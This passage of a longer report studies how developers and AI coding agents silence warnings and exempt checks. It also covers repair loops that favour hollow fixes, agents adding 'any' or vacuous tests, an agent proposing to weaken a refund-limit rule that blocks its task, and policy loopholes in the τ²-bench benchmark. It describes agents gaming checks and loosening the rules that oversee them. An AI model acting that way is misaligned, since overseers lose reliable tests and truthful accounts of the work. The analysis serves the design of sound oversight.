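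Outsiders then need to see the evidence to check that judgement, and a company may have good reasons to withhold it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had far more access to internal data than for the misalignment review. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers can't fully retrace its reasoning.

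## Silencing warnings instead of fixing code

People can tell an automated checker to stop reporting a problem, which they usually can't do with a human reviewer. Programmers call such an instruction a suppression. They have written suppressions in ordinary code for years, often in public projects where researchers can count them. These counts are some of the most direct evidence of how people respond to automated warnings, although the warnings concern code and not agent policies.

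### Four ways to silence a warning

A static analysis tool reads code without running it and looks for patterns that often indicate a mistake. *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (Kang, Aw and Lo, 2022) describes FindBugs, a tool for Java with more than 400 such patterns. Some match code that uses a value that might be missing. Because the tool doesn't run the program, it can't always determine whether the value will ever be missing, so it reports a possible defect and a developer has to decide whether the defect is real.

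Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, give a simple example. Python programmers conventionally begin each word in the name of a class, a unit of code, with a capital letter. Pylint, a checker for Python, therefore reports "invalid-name" for this line:

```python
class code_reader:
```

The developer can fix the problem by renaming the class:

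```python
class CodeReader:
```

Or the developer can keep the old name and add a comment that silences the warning:

```python
class code_reader:  # pylint: disable=invalid-name
```

Pylint reports nothing after either edit. Renaming takes more work because the developer also has to change the old name everywhere else it appears.

Developers can also silence warnings in larger parts of a project:

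| Method | What it silences |
|---|---|
| Comment on one line | One kind of warning on that line |
| Annotation (a label in the code) on a whole class | The chosen kinds of warning anywhere in the class |
| Configuration file | The chosen kinds of warning in certain files or in the whole project |
| Baseline (a list of the findings in the existing code) | Every finding on the list |

A baseline helps a team that adopts a checker late. Suppose an old project produces 2,000 warnings. If the team had to fix them all before letting the checker block changes, it might never turn blocking on. With a baseline, the checker ignores the old warnings and blocks only changes that add new ones.

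The drawback is that a team can create a baseline with one command, without reading anything on the list. Microsoft's *Pre-Commit Hook Rollout Template* uses a baseline with a tool that searches code for passwords and keys. If the code already contains a real password when the team creates the baseline, the tool will probably ignore it from then on, along with the harmless strings.

### Suppressions that no longer suppress anything

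Hu and colleagues searched popular Python projects and found 46 that used Pylint. These contained 7,357 suppressions, or about one for every 900 lines of code. Fourteen of the projects had none, while one had 3,200. The count includes only suppressions written as comments in the code. More than half of the projects also filtered out warnings through configuration files, so developers were silencing more warnings than these figures show.

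The researchers then studied ten of the projects in detail. Of the 1,873 suppressions in the latest versions, 952 (50.8%) didn't hide any warning. This can happen when a developer suppresses a warning, later fixes the problem, and forgets to delete the comment:

```python
class CodeReader:  # pylint: disable=invalid-name
```

Another 99 of the useless suppressions referred to a warning that Pylint's developers had since renamed. The share of useless suppressions varied from 3 of 104 in one project to 136 of 138 in another, so the overall figure of about half is a poor guide to any particular project.

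A forgotten suppression may later hide a new problem. Hu and colleagues examined 1,537 suppression histories and found 59 suppressions that hid more warnings in a later version of a file than in an earlier one. Together, these hid at least 184 additional warnings. Six of the 59 had stopped hiding warnings for a time before they began again.

In one case, a comment near the top of a test file originally hid three warnings. It later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down and about a different part of the program. The developers who wrote the later code probably never saw these warnings, so they couldn't have decided to ignore them. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person who changed the file was not the one who had added the suppression.

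These 59 cases are less than 4% of the histories, and the study doesn't report how many of the hidden warnings pointed to serious defects. It does suggest that broad suppressions are riskier, because whole-file suppressions accounted for 34 of the 59 cases but only 104 of the 1,873 suppressions in the latest versions.

### Why developers suppress warnings

Hu and colleagues also collected reasons for leaving 446 warnings unfixed. They reconstructed some from project histories, got others from developers who answered their questions, and took the rest from student projects in Java and JavaScript. False positives, or reports of problems that don't exist, were the most common reason, at 34.4%.

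The student projects make suppression look more justified than it may be in ordinary work. The students had an incentive to fix every warning that wasn't "truly unuseful", and the researchers excluded warnings that students had left by mistake. In the Python projects, 63 of the 206 warnings (31%) were false positives. In another 100 cases (49%), the developers understood the warning and chose not to follow it. Most of them preferred their own naming or style conventions, but in 26 cases they thought the fix would take too much work for too little benefit. For example, some didn't want to document 21 methods they considered self-explanatory.

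Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, studied 1,425 Java projects that referred to FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. Only about one in six contained any suppressions that the researchers could identify. Two of them independently classified a sample of suppressions from configuration files and another from annotations:

| Reason for the suppression | Configuration files (368) | Annotations (340) |
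|---|---|---|
| False positive | 5% | 4% |
| The tool's assumptions don't fit this code | 40% | 34% |
| The warning concerns test code | 7% | 16% |
| The file is outside the scope of the check, such as automatically generated code | 21% | 11% |
| Technical debt: the warning is correct, but the developers left the problem in place | 27% | 34% |

False positives are much rarer here than in Hu and colleagues' study, but much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies define them. Liargkovas and colleagues put a warning in the second row if the code matched the tool's description of a defect but the tool had made a false assumption about the code. Hu and colleagues counted some similar cases as false positives, such as when a checker treated tests written for one software library as if they belonged to another. Combining the first two rows raises the shares to 45% and 38%, slightly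 above Hu and colleagues' figure.

So most of the suppressed warnings in both samples didn't require a change to the code. But roughly three in ten were correct warnings about problems that the developers hadn't fixed, and many of these would have been easy to fix. Easy fixes made up 28% of the whole annotation sample. Liargkovas and colleagues inferred the reasons from the code, so they couldn't tell whether a developer had considered the problem or had just wanted the warning to go away.

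### When a suppression is the better response

Suppressing a warning can serve the purpose of a check better than obeying the checker. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), a paper on automatic repair, describes a case in which the checker SonarQube reported the field "enchantName" as unused. SonarQube's documentation advised developers to delete unused fields, but deleting this one would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube corrected the mistake. Until then, suppressing the warning kept the program working and made the remaining warnings easier to see.

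Hu and colleagues write that developers "should not feel bad about using suppressions", since these let them benefit from a useful but imperfect tool.

Even an unjustified suppression can do less harm than some other ways of removing a finding. Suppose a checker flags the rule "escalate unusual refunds" as vague, and two authors each avoid the work of choosing a sensible limit. One suppresses the finding, which leaves the vague rule next to a comment that any reviewer can find with a text search. The other enters a $10,000 limit that no refund can reach, and nothing in the file shows that there was ever a problem.

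Developers also have good reason to distrust a checker that is often wrong. Kang and colleagues note that, according to earlier work, up to 91% of warnings may be false alarms. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) says that developers may ignore warnings because they cannot act on them, do not trust the tool, or find that a bug is possible in theory but never occurs in practice.

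Agent-policy checkers can be just as noisy. An estimated 46% of the reports from Liu's linter were wrong when it read only the configuration file. After investigating several wrong reports, an author might well start suppressing new ones without reading them. Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google* warns that static analysis is useless, or even harmful, if developers have learned to ignore it.

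### Effective false positives

Google makes the people who write a check responsible for the unhelpful warnings it produces. Its engineers call a warning an "effective false positive" if a developer sees it and takes no positive action, even if the warning is technically correct.

Google's book on software engineering describes a Java command called "contains", which searches the values in a table. Programmers who use it often mean to search the keys, the labels under which the table stores the values, so a Google check flags the command. A developer who did want to search the values may still replace it with "containsValue", which does the same thing but has a clearer name. The code had no bug, but the warning led to an improvement, so it isn't an effective false positive. A warning about a real bug counts as an effective false positive if the developer doesn't understand it and does nothing.

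The rate for a check is

effective false positive rate = warnings seen but not acted on / warnings seen

According to Sourcegraph, Google expects new checks to keep this rate below 10%. Developers can also press a "Not useful" button beside a warning. The team that wrote the check reviews this feedback, and Google improves or removes checks that don't help. Google shows warnings during code review, when developers already expect to make changes.

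Suppose an agent-policy checker reports 100 rules that have no test, and authors write tests for 70 of them and ignore the other 30. The rate of ignored reports is 30%, three times Google's limit. If the authors ignored those reports because they were wrong or confusing, the checker's makers should improve the check or withdraw it. But if the authors ignored them because tests take hours to write, withdrawing the check would leave 30 real gaps unreported.

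The measure also doesn't distinguish hollow fixes from substantive ones. An author who responds to a finding about vagueness by entering an arbitrary $10,000 limit has taken action, so the finding doesn't count as a false positive. If every author did this, the check would have an effective false positive rate of zero and would look very successful.

Other measures based on what developers do have similar problems. Kang and colleagues examined a common research method that treats a warning as fixed if a later version of the code no longer triggers it, and found that its results didn't always match the judgement of people who read the code. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025), a dataset of warnings in Java code, acknowledges that developers may have left a warning alone because they didn't know about it. Google's measure largely avoids this problem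 because it counts only warnings that developers have seen.

### Putting conditions on suppressions

Organisations can also set conditions for suppressing a finding. Each condition makes careless suppressions harder, but an author can meet any of them in form only.

AgentShield's *Suppressions*, the documentation for a security scanner for AI agent extensions, describes suppressions that each contain a fingerprint, a code that identifies a single finding. A suppression this narrow can't hide later findings. But an author who receives 300 findings could write a short script to suppress them one by one without anyone reading them.

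At the other extreme, AWS lets developers give an AI code reviewer "context hints" in plain English. One of AWS's examples begins "The backend is a trusted system". The hint doesn't name a particular finding, so its scope depends on how the model interprets it. It could lead the model to dismiss a problem the developer had never considered.

Without a written reason, a later developer can't easily tell whether it is safe to remove a suppression. The security scan in Microsoft's toolkit requires a reason of at least 10 characters, but "Not needed" is long enough to meet that requirement. A higher minimum would mostly produce longer filler. A useful reason is one that another person can check, such as "The supervisor reads every refund request above $500".

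Suppressions tend to accumulate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of security rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore certain events. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. These figures are approximate because a program identified the exclusions and one researcher checked a sample by hand.

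Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people usually review a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exclusion prevents that alarm. Removals became rare with time, and about three quarters of them came within a year. Maintainers were no quicker to remove exclusions from the only rule covering a type of attack, although there were just 71 such exclusions. Many of the old exclusions may still be correct, but it seems unlikely that anyone has checked them.

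An expiry date on an exception gives someone a reason to review it. SafeDep, which makes a checker for a project's third-party software, requires one for every exception. Unless the checker also sets a maximum period, an author could enter a date in 2099. Even with a limit, the author could renew each exception every year by changing one digit. A long list makes renewal without review more likely, because someone with 300 exceptions expiring in the same week has little time to reconsider them.

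**Reports of unused suppressions.** A checker can list suppressions that no longer hide anything so that developers can delete them. Hu and colleagues know of only one tool that offers this, Pylint, and the option is off by default. Such a report should have found the 952 useless suppressions in the ten projects they studied. It would have helped less with the 59 suppressions that went on to hide more warnings, because only six of them were ever useless.

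An author can clear this report by suppressing warnings more broadly, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a file has ten comments that each suppress the same kind of warning on one line, and nine of them are unused. The author replaces all ten with one comment that covers the whole file. The new comment still hides one warning, so the checker counts it as used, but it will also hide any later warning of the same kind in the file.

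A reviewer who sees "0 findings" can't tell whether the author fixed the problems or suppressed the warnings. *Exempting Rules*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a compliance script that reports an approved exception as an exemption rather than a failure. If an agent-policy checker reported "14 passed, 6 exempt", a reviewer would know to ask about the six. But an author could make that number look better by combining the six into one broad exemption.

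Pressure to reduce the number of suppressions can also lead authors to choose hollow fixes, which aren't counted. In the earlier example, the meaningless $10,000 limit took the author an expected 1.2 hours. A busy author will probably choose a suppression instead if it takes ten minutes, and that leaves a visible record. But if a suppression requires a ticket, an approval and two hours of work, the meaningless limit is quicker. The figures are illustrative, but they show why stricter conditions on suppressions can backfire unless someone also looks for hollow fixes.

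### Exemptions from agent-policy checks

Nobody seems to have counted how often authors exempt agent policies from checks, but the exemptions file for Microsoft's security scan shows what exemption rules can look like. Microsoft's *Security Scanning for Plugin Contributors* describes the scan, which checks plugins (add-ons for agents) for passwords in the code, outside software with known vulnerabilities, and dangerous commands. The file doesn't exempt policies from the toolkit's schema check, but an organisation could use a similar file for its own policy checks.

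The scan blocks a change if it finds a problem rated critical or high. To exempt such a problem, a developer must give a reason, an approver's name and the number of a tracking ticket. An exemption needs an expiry date only if the developer marks it as temporary. When that date passes, the scan reports the problem again. The developer can avoid this by not marking the exemption as temporary, although Microsoft also promises periodic reviews, including one before a plugin enters its curated marketplace.

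Microsoft's page doesn't describe any check that the approver agreed or is a different person from the author. In one sample entry, the approver is "my-alias". Another sample exempts a vulnerability in a software package without naming an approver, although the page elsewhere labels the same vulnerability critical. The omission may be an oversight, but developers often copy samples.

An exemption can apply to one line or to a whole file. One of Microsoft's samples allows a web server's debug mode in one file because the program turns it on only during development. The entry doesn't give a line number, so it would probably also cover debug mode if someone later turned it on in production elsewhere in the file, even though the stated reason would no longer be true.

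Some exemptions are built into the checks, so they never appear in the file. In Microsoft's rollout template, the check for unfinished code skips any file with "test" in its path. This is sensible for test files, which often contain unfinished code on purpose, but the check would also skip "latest_refunds.py", because "latest" contains "test".

Reviewers may also have trouble seeing how much a team has exempted. The scan output mosiddi describes includes the number of findings and the number that block a change, but he doesn't mention a separate count of exemptions.

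To reduce noise, Microsoft's *Advisory-to-Blocking Graduation Checklist* requires at least two weeks in which checks only warn, with no false positives that would have blocked legitimate work, before they can block anyone. It also recommends a review 30 days after blocking begins. This should spare authors many needless exemptions, but a project could meet the requirement without testing the checks if nobody edited a policy during the two weeks.

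An organisation could use the same fields for exemptions from its policy checks. For the writer who wants to skip the refund test because a supervisor reads every large request, the exemption could take either of these forms:

| Field | Boilerplate | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All checks on the refund policy | The missing test for the $500 limit |
| Reason | "Reviewed, no issues" | "The supervisor reads every request above $500 before the agent pays" |
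| Approver | The author | The supervisor |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2099 | 31 March 2027 |

A presence check would accept both entries. The useful entry could still be false, but a reviewer can check it by taking one week's refunds above $500 and comparing each payment time with the time in the supervisor's log. If the agent paid any of them before the supervisor read the request, the reason for the exemption is false and the author needs to write the test.

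## When an AI agent writes the fix

A language model may write the edit that clears a finding. A program passes the checker's message to the model, the model edits the file, and the check runs again. This repeats, with the new message each time, until the check passes or the model runs out of attempts.

### Why the loop favours easy edits

The loop keeps the first edit that passes, which favours edits that pass easily. Suppose a model is clearing the findings on "escalate unusual refunds", and 30% of its attempts are hollow, such as setting a $10,000 limit and testing only that the rule appears in the file. These all pass. The other 70% are substantive and include a real test of the refund agent, which can fail because of a misspelt tool name or a wrong amount, so only three in ten of them pass. Out of 100 attempts, 30 hollow ones and 21 substantive ones would pass, so the first edit to pass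 would be hollow 59% of the time (30/51), even though most attempts are substantive.

These figures are illustrative and treat each attempt as independent. A real model receives the error messages, which could help it correct the tool name or lead it to drop the difficult test. Either way, the selection requires no intention to deceive, since it would happen even if the model drew its edits at random.

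A loop driven by failures also gives the model little information about defects that don't cause a failure. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 314 changes to Java programs and asked them to update the tests. They scored the agents on F1, a measure that falls if an agent misses tests that need work or edits tests that don't. The average was 59.9% for tests that the change had caused to fail, but 35.8% for stale tests, which still pass but don't check the new behaviour. In one case, a program had changed how it laid out web pages, but an old test removed all line breaks before comparing the results, so it couldn't detect the change.

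The instructions had warned the agents that passing tests alone was "insufficient". The scores may be somewhat harsh, because the project developers' own edits were taken as the right answer. Still, a vacuous rule in an agent policy resembles a stale test in that no failure directs the model to it.

### Type checks and the keyword "any"

*LLMs Will Cheese Your Types* (2026), by a Haskell programmer, describes what such loops produce. Models often switch off a warning because this is "the simplest approach". They also misuse fields that accept any text. For example, one model reported an invalid group by putting the message in the error for an unknown user instead of adding a new kind of error. The programmer thinks that nearly all such shortcuts are unjustified and that only a person should switch off a warning. This is one person's impression and is not based on a count.

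Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, counted similar shortcuts in TypeScript. This language adds types to JavaScript, so that programmers can state what kind of value each variable holds. A type checker then looks for mismatches before the program runs:

```typescript
function payRefund(amount: number) { /* pays the customer */ }

payRefund("fifty dollars");  // the type checker reports an error
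```

The substantive fix is to pass the number 50. A developer can also replace "number" with "any", which makes the type checker accept every value and stop checking how the function uses it. The error report disappears, but the program may still fail later when it tries to pay "fifty dollars".

Lee and colleagues compared 545 type-changing pull requests by agents with 269 by people. The agents' pull requests added "any" an average of 2.16 times each, nine times the average of 0.24 for people's. Agents also used more of two other constructs that bypass checks. A non-null assertion makes the type checker assume that a value isn't missing, and a type assertion makes it treat a value as a particular type, in both cases without proof.

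The researchers had expected agents to use types to get around checks, but their data can't show that they did. They counted keywords in the finished pull requests and didn't record whether each "any" followed an error message, as it would in a case of evasion. The agents also used more of the advanced type features that don't bypass checks, and one of them, GitHub Copilot, removed "any" more often than it added it. The counts are per pull request, so larger changes by agents could explain part of the gap. The data date from October 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved since.

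Maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of people's. This 1.8-fold difference is poor evidence that reviewers prefer agents' code or overlook its shortcuts, because a much larger share of people's pull requests had no decision. Maintainers rejected 42.6% of the agents' and 2.6% of people's, which left about 12% of the agents' and 72% of people's undecided. Among those with a decision, maintainers accepted 52% of the agents' and 91% of people's.

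Lee and colleagues also pooled pull requests from different projects, which can distort a comparison. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. In the pooled data, agents and people changed tests almost equally often (60.1% and 59.4% of pull requests). Within a typical project, and for changes of the same size, agents changed tests in 55.0% of pull requests and people in 45.8%. Pooling hid this difference because the agents' pull requests came disproportionately from projects that test less.

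### The tests that agents write

Many repair loops end by running the project's tests. If an agent wrote those tests too, a weak test can let a weak fix through.

Requiring tests with every change does not ensure that the tests run the changed code. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the tests of merged pull requests with and without the agents' additions. The agents' tests increased coverage of the changed lines in only 23 of 64 Java pull requests and 136 of 605 Python ones. In many of the other Java cases, existing tests already ran every changed line. That was rare in Python, where about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain added new tests that missed the agent's own changes. The researchers didn't measure people's tests in the same way, so people may do no better.

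A test can also run the code without checking how it works with other systems. Programmers often replace a real component with a stand-in, called a mock. A test of the refund agent, for example, should use a mock payment service so that it doesn't send real money. But if the mock always returns "paid", the test will pass even when the real service would refuse the payment. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) studied commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by names containing words such as "mock" or "fake" and didn't judge whether each one was appropriate. Within Java projects, Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in how often new tests created mocks, though their estimate was imprecise.

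Assertions, the statements in a test that compare a result with the expected one, are harder to judge automatically. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used a program to class assertions in Python tests as strong or weak, mainly by their form. It rated 85.4% of agents' assertions as strong and 88.1% of people's. That small gap means little, because the program couldn't classify 11.6% of agents' assertions, compared with 1.5% of people's. Agents tried about twice as many kinds of unusual input, such as zero or an empty list, but their tests also had more features that can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next.

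An assertion with a strong form can still check nothing useful. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a task in which the model GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes email. The model chose a mailbox with two messages, both already read, so the function had nothing to do. Its test asserted that the function returned exactly 0, a check that Jhanglani and colleagues' program would probably class as strong, and that it left both messages in place. The test still passed when the function was replaced with one that always does nothing and returns 0. A better test would include an unread message and confirm that the function marks it as read. *SWE Atlas* reports that this pattern recurred in the failures of leading models.

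Other results favour agents. Milanese and colleagues found that 6.4% of the test methods added by agents had no assertion or similar check of their own, compared with 10.6% of those added by people. Part of this gap may arise because people more often put their checks in separate helper functions. When editing existing tests, agents added assertions more often than people and almost never removed a test's last check, which is the most obvious way to make a failing test pass. However, all the tests came from merged pull requests, so reviewers may have already caught the worst ones.

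Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, tested whether individual tests catch real faults. Leith undid the code change that each test accompanied and ran the test again, which should make a useful test fail. Of 298 tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for one program, 96.6% failed as they should. The figures for Django and Pandas, two well-known projects with mainly human-written tests, were 97.7% and 95.4%. In all three projects, the main reason a test still passed was an assertion too loose to distinguish the old behaviour from the new. The method overstates how well tests of new functions catch faults, because undoing the change deletes the function and even a poor test then fails. But Leith also inserted artificial faults into the code, and the three sets of tests caught similar shares of them.

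Recent agents can therefore write tests about as well as experienced developers. But Leith's program came from ordinary development, and in 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited tests, nobody had asked for them. None of these studies isolated the effect of requiring an agent to produce a test before its change can pass a gate.

### Deciding whether a warning is real

If a warning is wrong, a repair loop that can only change code may damage a working program. The repair system in *CodeCureAgent* therefore begins by classifying the warning. A language model reads the checker's documentation and the surrounding code, then judges whether the rule applies, whether the developer might have broken it on purpose, and whether the code can be changed without breaking the program. If the model concludes that the warning is real, it edits the code. Otherwise it suppresses the warning. The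 system accepts the first edit that removes the warning, introduces no new ones, and leaves the project able to build and pass its tests.

The researchers tried this on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, using GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model from 2025. For 96.8% of the warnings, the system produced an edit that passed every check. One of the researchers then inspected 291 results, each for a different rule. The model had classified 91.8% of these warnings correctly, and 86.3% ended with a correct fix or suppression.

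Letting the model use the error messages to try again raised the number of edits that passed the checks from 751 to 968 out of 1,000.

The checks were much less useful for catching mistaken suppressions. A suppression doesn't change the program's behaviour, so almost all of them passed (303 of 304). In 19 of the 100 "false positive" verdicts that the researcher inspected, the model had dismissed a valid warning. By contrast, only 5 of the 191 warnings it had classified as real were false alarms.

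Even a genuine fix can weaken as the loop continues. One warning concerned zip bombs, small archive files that expand to an enormous size and can crash a program. The model limited how far a file could expand, but two tests failed because their files exceeded the limit. The model then raised the limit, and the tests passed. The higher limit may well be correct, since the program has to open ordinary files. But those tests would also have passed with a limit too high to stop any zip bomb. A held-out scenario containing an actual zip bomb could show whether the new limit still stops one.

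### Turning instructions into checks

The same loop can make agents follow a written policy. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) compiles an instruction file such as AGENTS.md into executable checks. It first uses the file's headings to work out where each instruction applies. For example, "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. Language models then turn each rule into a check. Some checks intercept commands before they run, while others examine the code or the connections between its parts. For principles that need judgement, a language model reviews the change and can only issue warnings.

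Sharma tested the system on 300 programming tasks from 12 projects. An agent that received messages from the checks finished 88.3% of the tasks with no violations left, compared with 67.0% for an agent that had only the instruction file and 50.3% for one that received comments from a second language model.

Those figures come from the same checks that guided the first agent, so its high score was to be expected. The checks also make mistakes. Human reviewers upheld about 83% of 384 violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code, so an agent that clears every report will sometimes be obeying a rule that nobody wrote. The benchmark's own tests are better evidence because they are separate from the checks. The agent with ContextCov solved 57.3% of the tasks and the one with only the instruction file solved 53.0%, so following the checks didn't make the agent worse at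 producing working code.

### When an agent proposes to change its own instructions

ContextCov interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. If an instruction file contains "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing software packages), the system blocks three competing tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. The blocked agent receives an error message that quotes the rule. If the agent concludes that the rule is too broad, it can propose a change to the file.

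Sharma argues that this makes policies more precise. On this view, ambiguity is a defect, and a rule with valid exceptions should state them. When a check blocks the agent, either the agent was wrong or the instructions need updating, and Sharma expects the project to improve in both cases. Developers can also read the generated check to see how the system interpreted a phrase such as "clean architecture", which they couldn't do if the phrase stayed in a prompt.

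Someone may also weaken a rule that was right. Suppose an instruction file contains the rule "Do not change refund limits without the finance team's approval". A coding agent has to repair a failing refund test, and the quickest way is to raise the limit. The check blocks the edit, so the agent proposes adding "except when a failing test requires it" to the rule. The new rule is more precise and easy to enforce, but it lets any agent raise the limit by writing a test that fails.

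The agent has a conflict of interest because the rule blocks the test repair it was asked to make. This can affect its proposal even if the agent is honest. It can see from the task and the error message what the rule is blocking, but the instruction file may not explain what the rule protects. Its proposals are therefore likely to favor allowing the blocked action. This is an inference, since Sharma didn't measure how often agents propose changes or whether those changes are good.

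Sharma assumes that authorised maintainers write the instructions, and recommends guarding AGENTS.md as strictly as the files that control a project's automated builds. An agent that could approve its own proposal would break that assumption. The approver should be a person who is responsible for what the rule protects and doesn't need the blocked task finished. For the refund limit, that is someone in finance rather than the developer who assigned the task and wants it finished. A second copy of the same model would also be a poor choice, because it could repeat the first one's misreading.

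The old rule should stay in force until that person decides. The proposal should be separate from the agent's other work, so that nobody approves it by accident while reviewing a long code change. It should state what the check blocked and what the new wording would allow. Changes to the file where ContextCov stores its generated checks should need the same approval, because developers can edit that file directly and weaken a rule without changing the policy.

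This takes people's time. Many proposals will be justified because the checks are sometimes wrong, so an approver who has accepted 20 sensible corrections may not read the next one closely. But a careful approver can often find a better change than the one the agent suggested. In the refund example, finance could reject the exception for failing tests and instead let agents change the limits in test data, which doesn't affect any customer's payment.

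## Patching test cases while the policy stays ambiguous

An agent can fail a test because it made a mistake, or because the policy has two reasonable readings and the test accepts only one. In the second case, the author can clarify the policy, or leave it ambiguous and edit the test until the ambiguity no longer affects the result. The maintainers of τ²-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents, edited the tests.

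The benchmark comes from Sierra, a company that builds such agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while helping the customer with tools that read and change a database. A grader compares the result with a single expected answer. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, an audit that appeared in September 2026, Hongliu Cao of the travel technology company Amadeus looked for places where the policy doesn't determine that answer.

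### Four tests for each clause

Cao first read the airline and retail policies without looking at how any agent had behaved, and applied four tests to each clause:

- Scope: does the clause cover this situation at all?
- Boundary: does it cover edge cases, such as a change that costs nothing?
- Composition: if several clauses apply, is it clear how they combine?
- Assumption: does the clause depend on something it leaves unstated?

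AI tools suggested possible ambiguities, and Cao decided which were real. Cao calls them loopholes, meaning points on which a competent agent could justify more than one action from the policy's text, even if nobody is trying to get around the rules.

In the second step, Cao used records of agents' runs. When an agent failed a task, Cao counted the task as affected by a loophole only if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was ambiguous or did not cover the situation, and a competent human employee could have defended the same decision. Cao excluded ordinary mistakes. Cao also excluded tasks whose expected answer was wrong on every reading of the policy, because those tasks need a corrected answer key rather than a clearer policy.

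Cao found 17 loopholes and sorted them using five categories:

| Kind of loophole | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap: no clause covers the situation | The airline bans changes to some tickets, but no clause covers cancelling one and booking another | 4 |
| Silence on an edge case: a clause covers the topic but not this case | It is unclear whether a customer must give a payment method when the price difference is zero | 6 |
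| Implicit precondition: a rule depends on something undefined | A customer can cancel "within the last 24 hrs", but it is unclear whether exactly 24 hours counts | 4 |
| Compositional ambiguity: two rules are clear, but not whether an agent may apply one after the other | A customer upgrades a ticket and then changes the flight | 3 |
| Conflicting clauses: two clear rules contradict each other | None confirmed | 0 |

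The total depends partly on how finely the auditor divides the problems. Two of the six edge cases concern the same condition in the airline's compensation clause and affect the same two tasks, so another auditor might count them as one.

### Results on the airline tasks

The audit used three models from 2025: GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. The audit confirmed five of the 17 loopholes from the run records, and these affected seven airline tasks. The other 12 rest on Cao's reading of the policies, mostly because no task involves them.

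| Model | Success on the 7 affected tasks | Success on the other 43 airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |
| Average | 37% | 51% |

Cao argues that ambiguity explains the gap better than difficulty, because harder tasks should have hurt the strongest model least, but GPT-5 lost the most. The models were also less consistent on the affected tasks, where the variance between a model's four attempts at a task averaged 0.110, compared with 0.068 on the other tasks.

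How Cao chose the tasks probably explains part of both differences. The second step examined failures, so a task that every model passed every time was very unlikely to end up in the affected group. Some failures were also unrelated to the policy. Seven of Kimi's 28 runs on the affected tasks stopped because of repeated tool errors or missing data.

Single runs show the effect of ambiguity more clearly. In task 27, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The policy allows the agent to offer $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 interpreted this as requiring a change first, so in one run it changed the flights and then issued a $150 certificate, the expected amount. The run scored zero because the flights are unchanged in the answer key. None of the 12 runs on this task passed.

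A single extra change to the database can therefore decide the grade. In *SABER* (2025), Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon studied an earlier version of the benchmark. On its airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 55% to 92%, depending on the model.

### Why the retail ambiguities did no harm

The retail policy had two loopholes, but neither affected a task. It lets an agent modify an order only once but doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. It also doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel or return an order after modifying it.

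The shop's tools prevented agents from acting on either ambiguity. An agent can change an order only while its status is "pending", and a modification changes that status, so the software rejects any further change. The airline's tools leave more to the agent, and the airline's policy warns that "the API does not check" whether a customer is eligible for a cancellation or compensation.

Enforcing rules through tools can also hide a bad rule. A shop might want to let customers cancel an order after changing its colour, but the software will block the cancellation. The benchmark wouldn't reveal this problem, because the software blocks every agent in the same way.

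Cao suggests that a policy's ambiguities cause trouble when the policy is too complex for the tools to enforce. Comparing the airline and retail policies can't establish this, because the airline has both the more complex policy and the weaker enforcement. The airline has 24 "if" conditions in its policy and 18 checks in its tools, while retail has 13 conditions and 32 checks. Cao acknowledges that separating the two factors would require more policies or an experiment that varies one factor at a time.

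### Upgrading a ticket in order to change it

The policy for basic economy, the airline's cheapest ticket, is that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Customers with other tickets can change flights, and all customers, including those with basic economy tickets, can "change cabin without changing the flights". The policy is unclear on whether a customer can pay to upgrade from basic economy to ordinary economy and then change the flight.

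"Without changing the flights" could mean that anyone who upgrades has to keep the original flights, or only that a customer can change cabin and keep the same flights. Even on the stricter reading, an agent could upgrade the ticket without touching the flights, then change the flights on a ticket that is no longer basic economy, and argue that it has followed every rule. The policy doesn't state whether the original restrictions still apply after the upgrade.

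Either answer could suit an airline. If it restricts cheap tickets to encourage people to buy more expensive ones, it gets the extra money when the customer upgrades. But if it sold the seats cheaply to fill a particular flight, it may want those passengers to stay on that flight.

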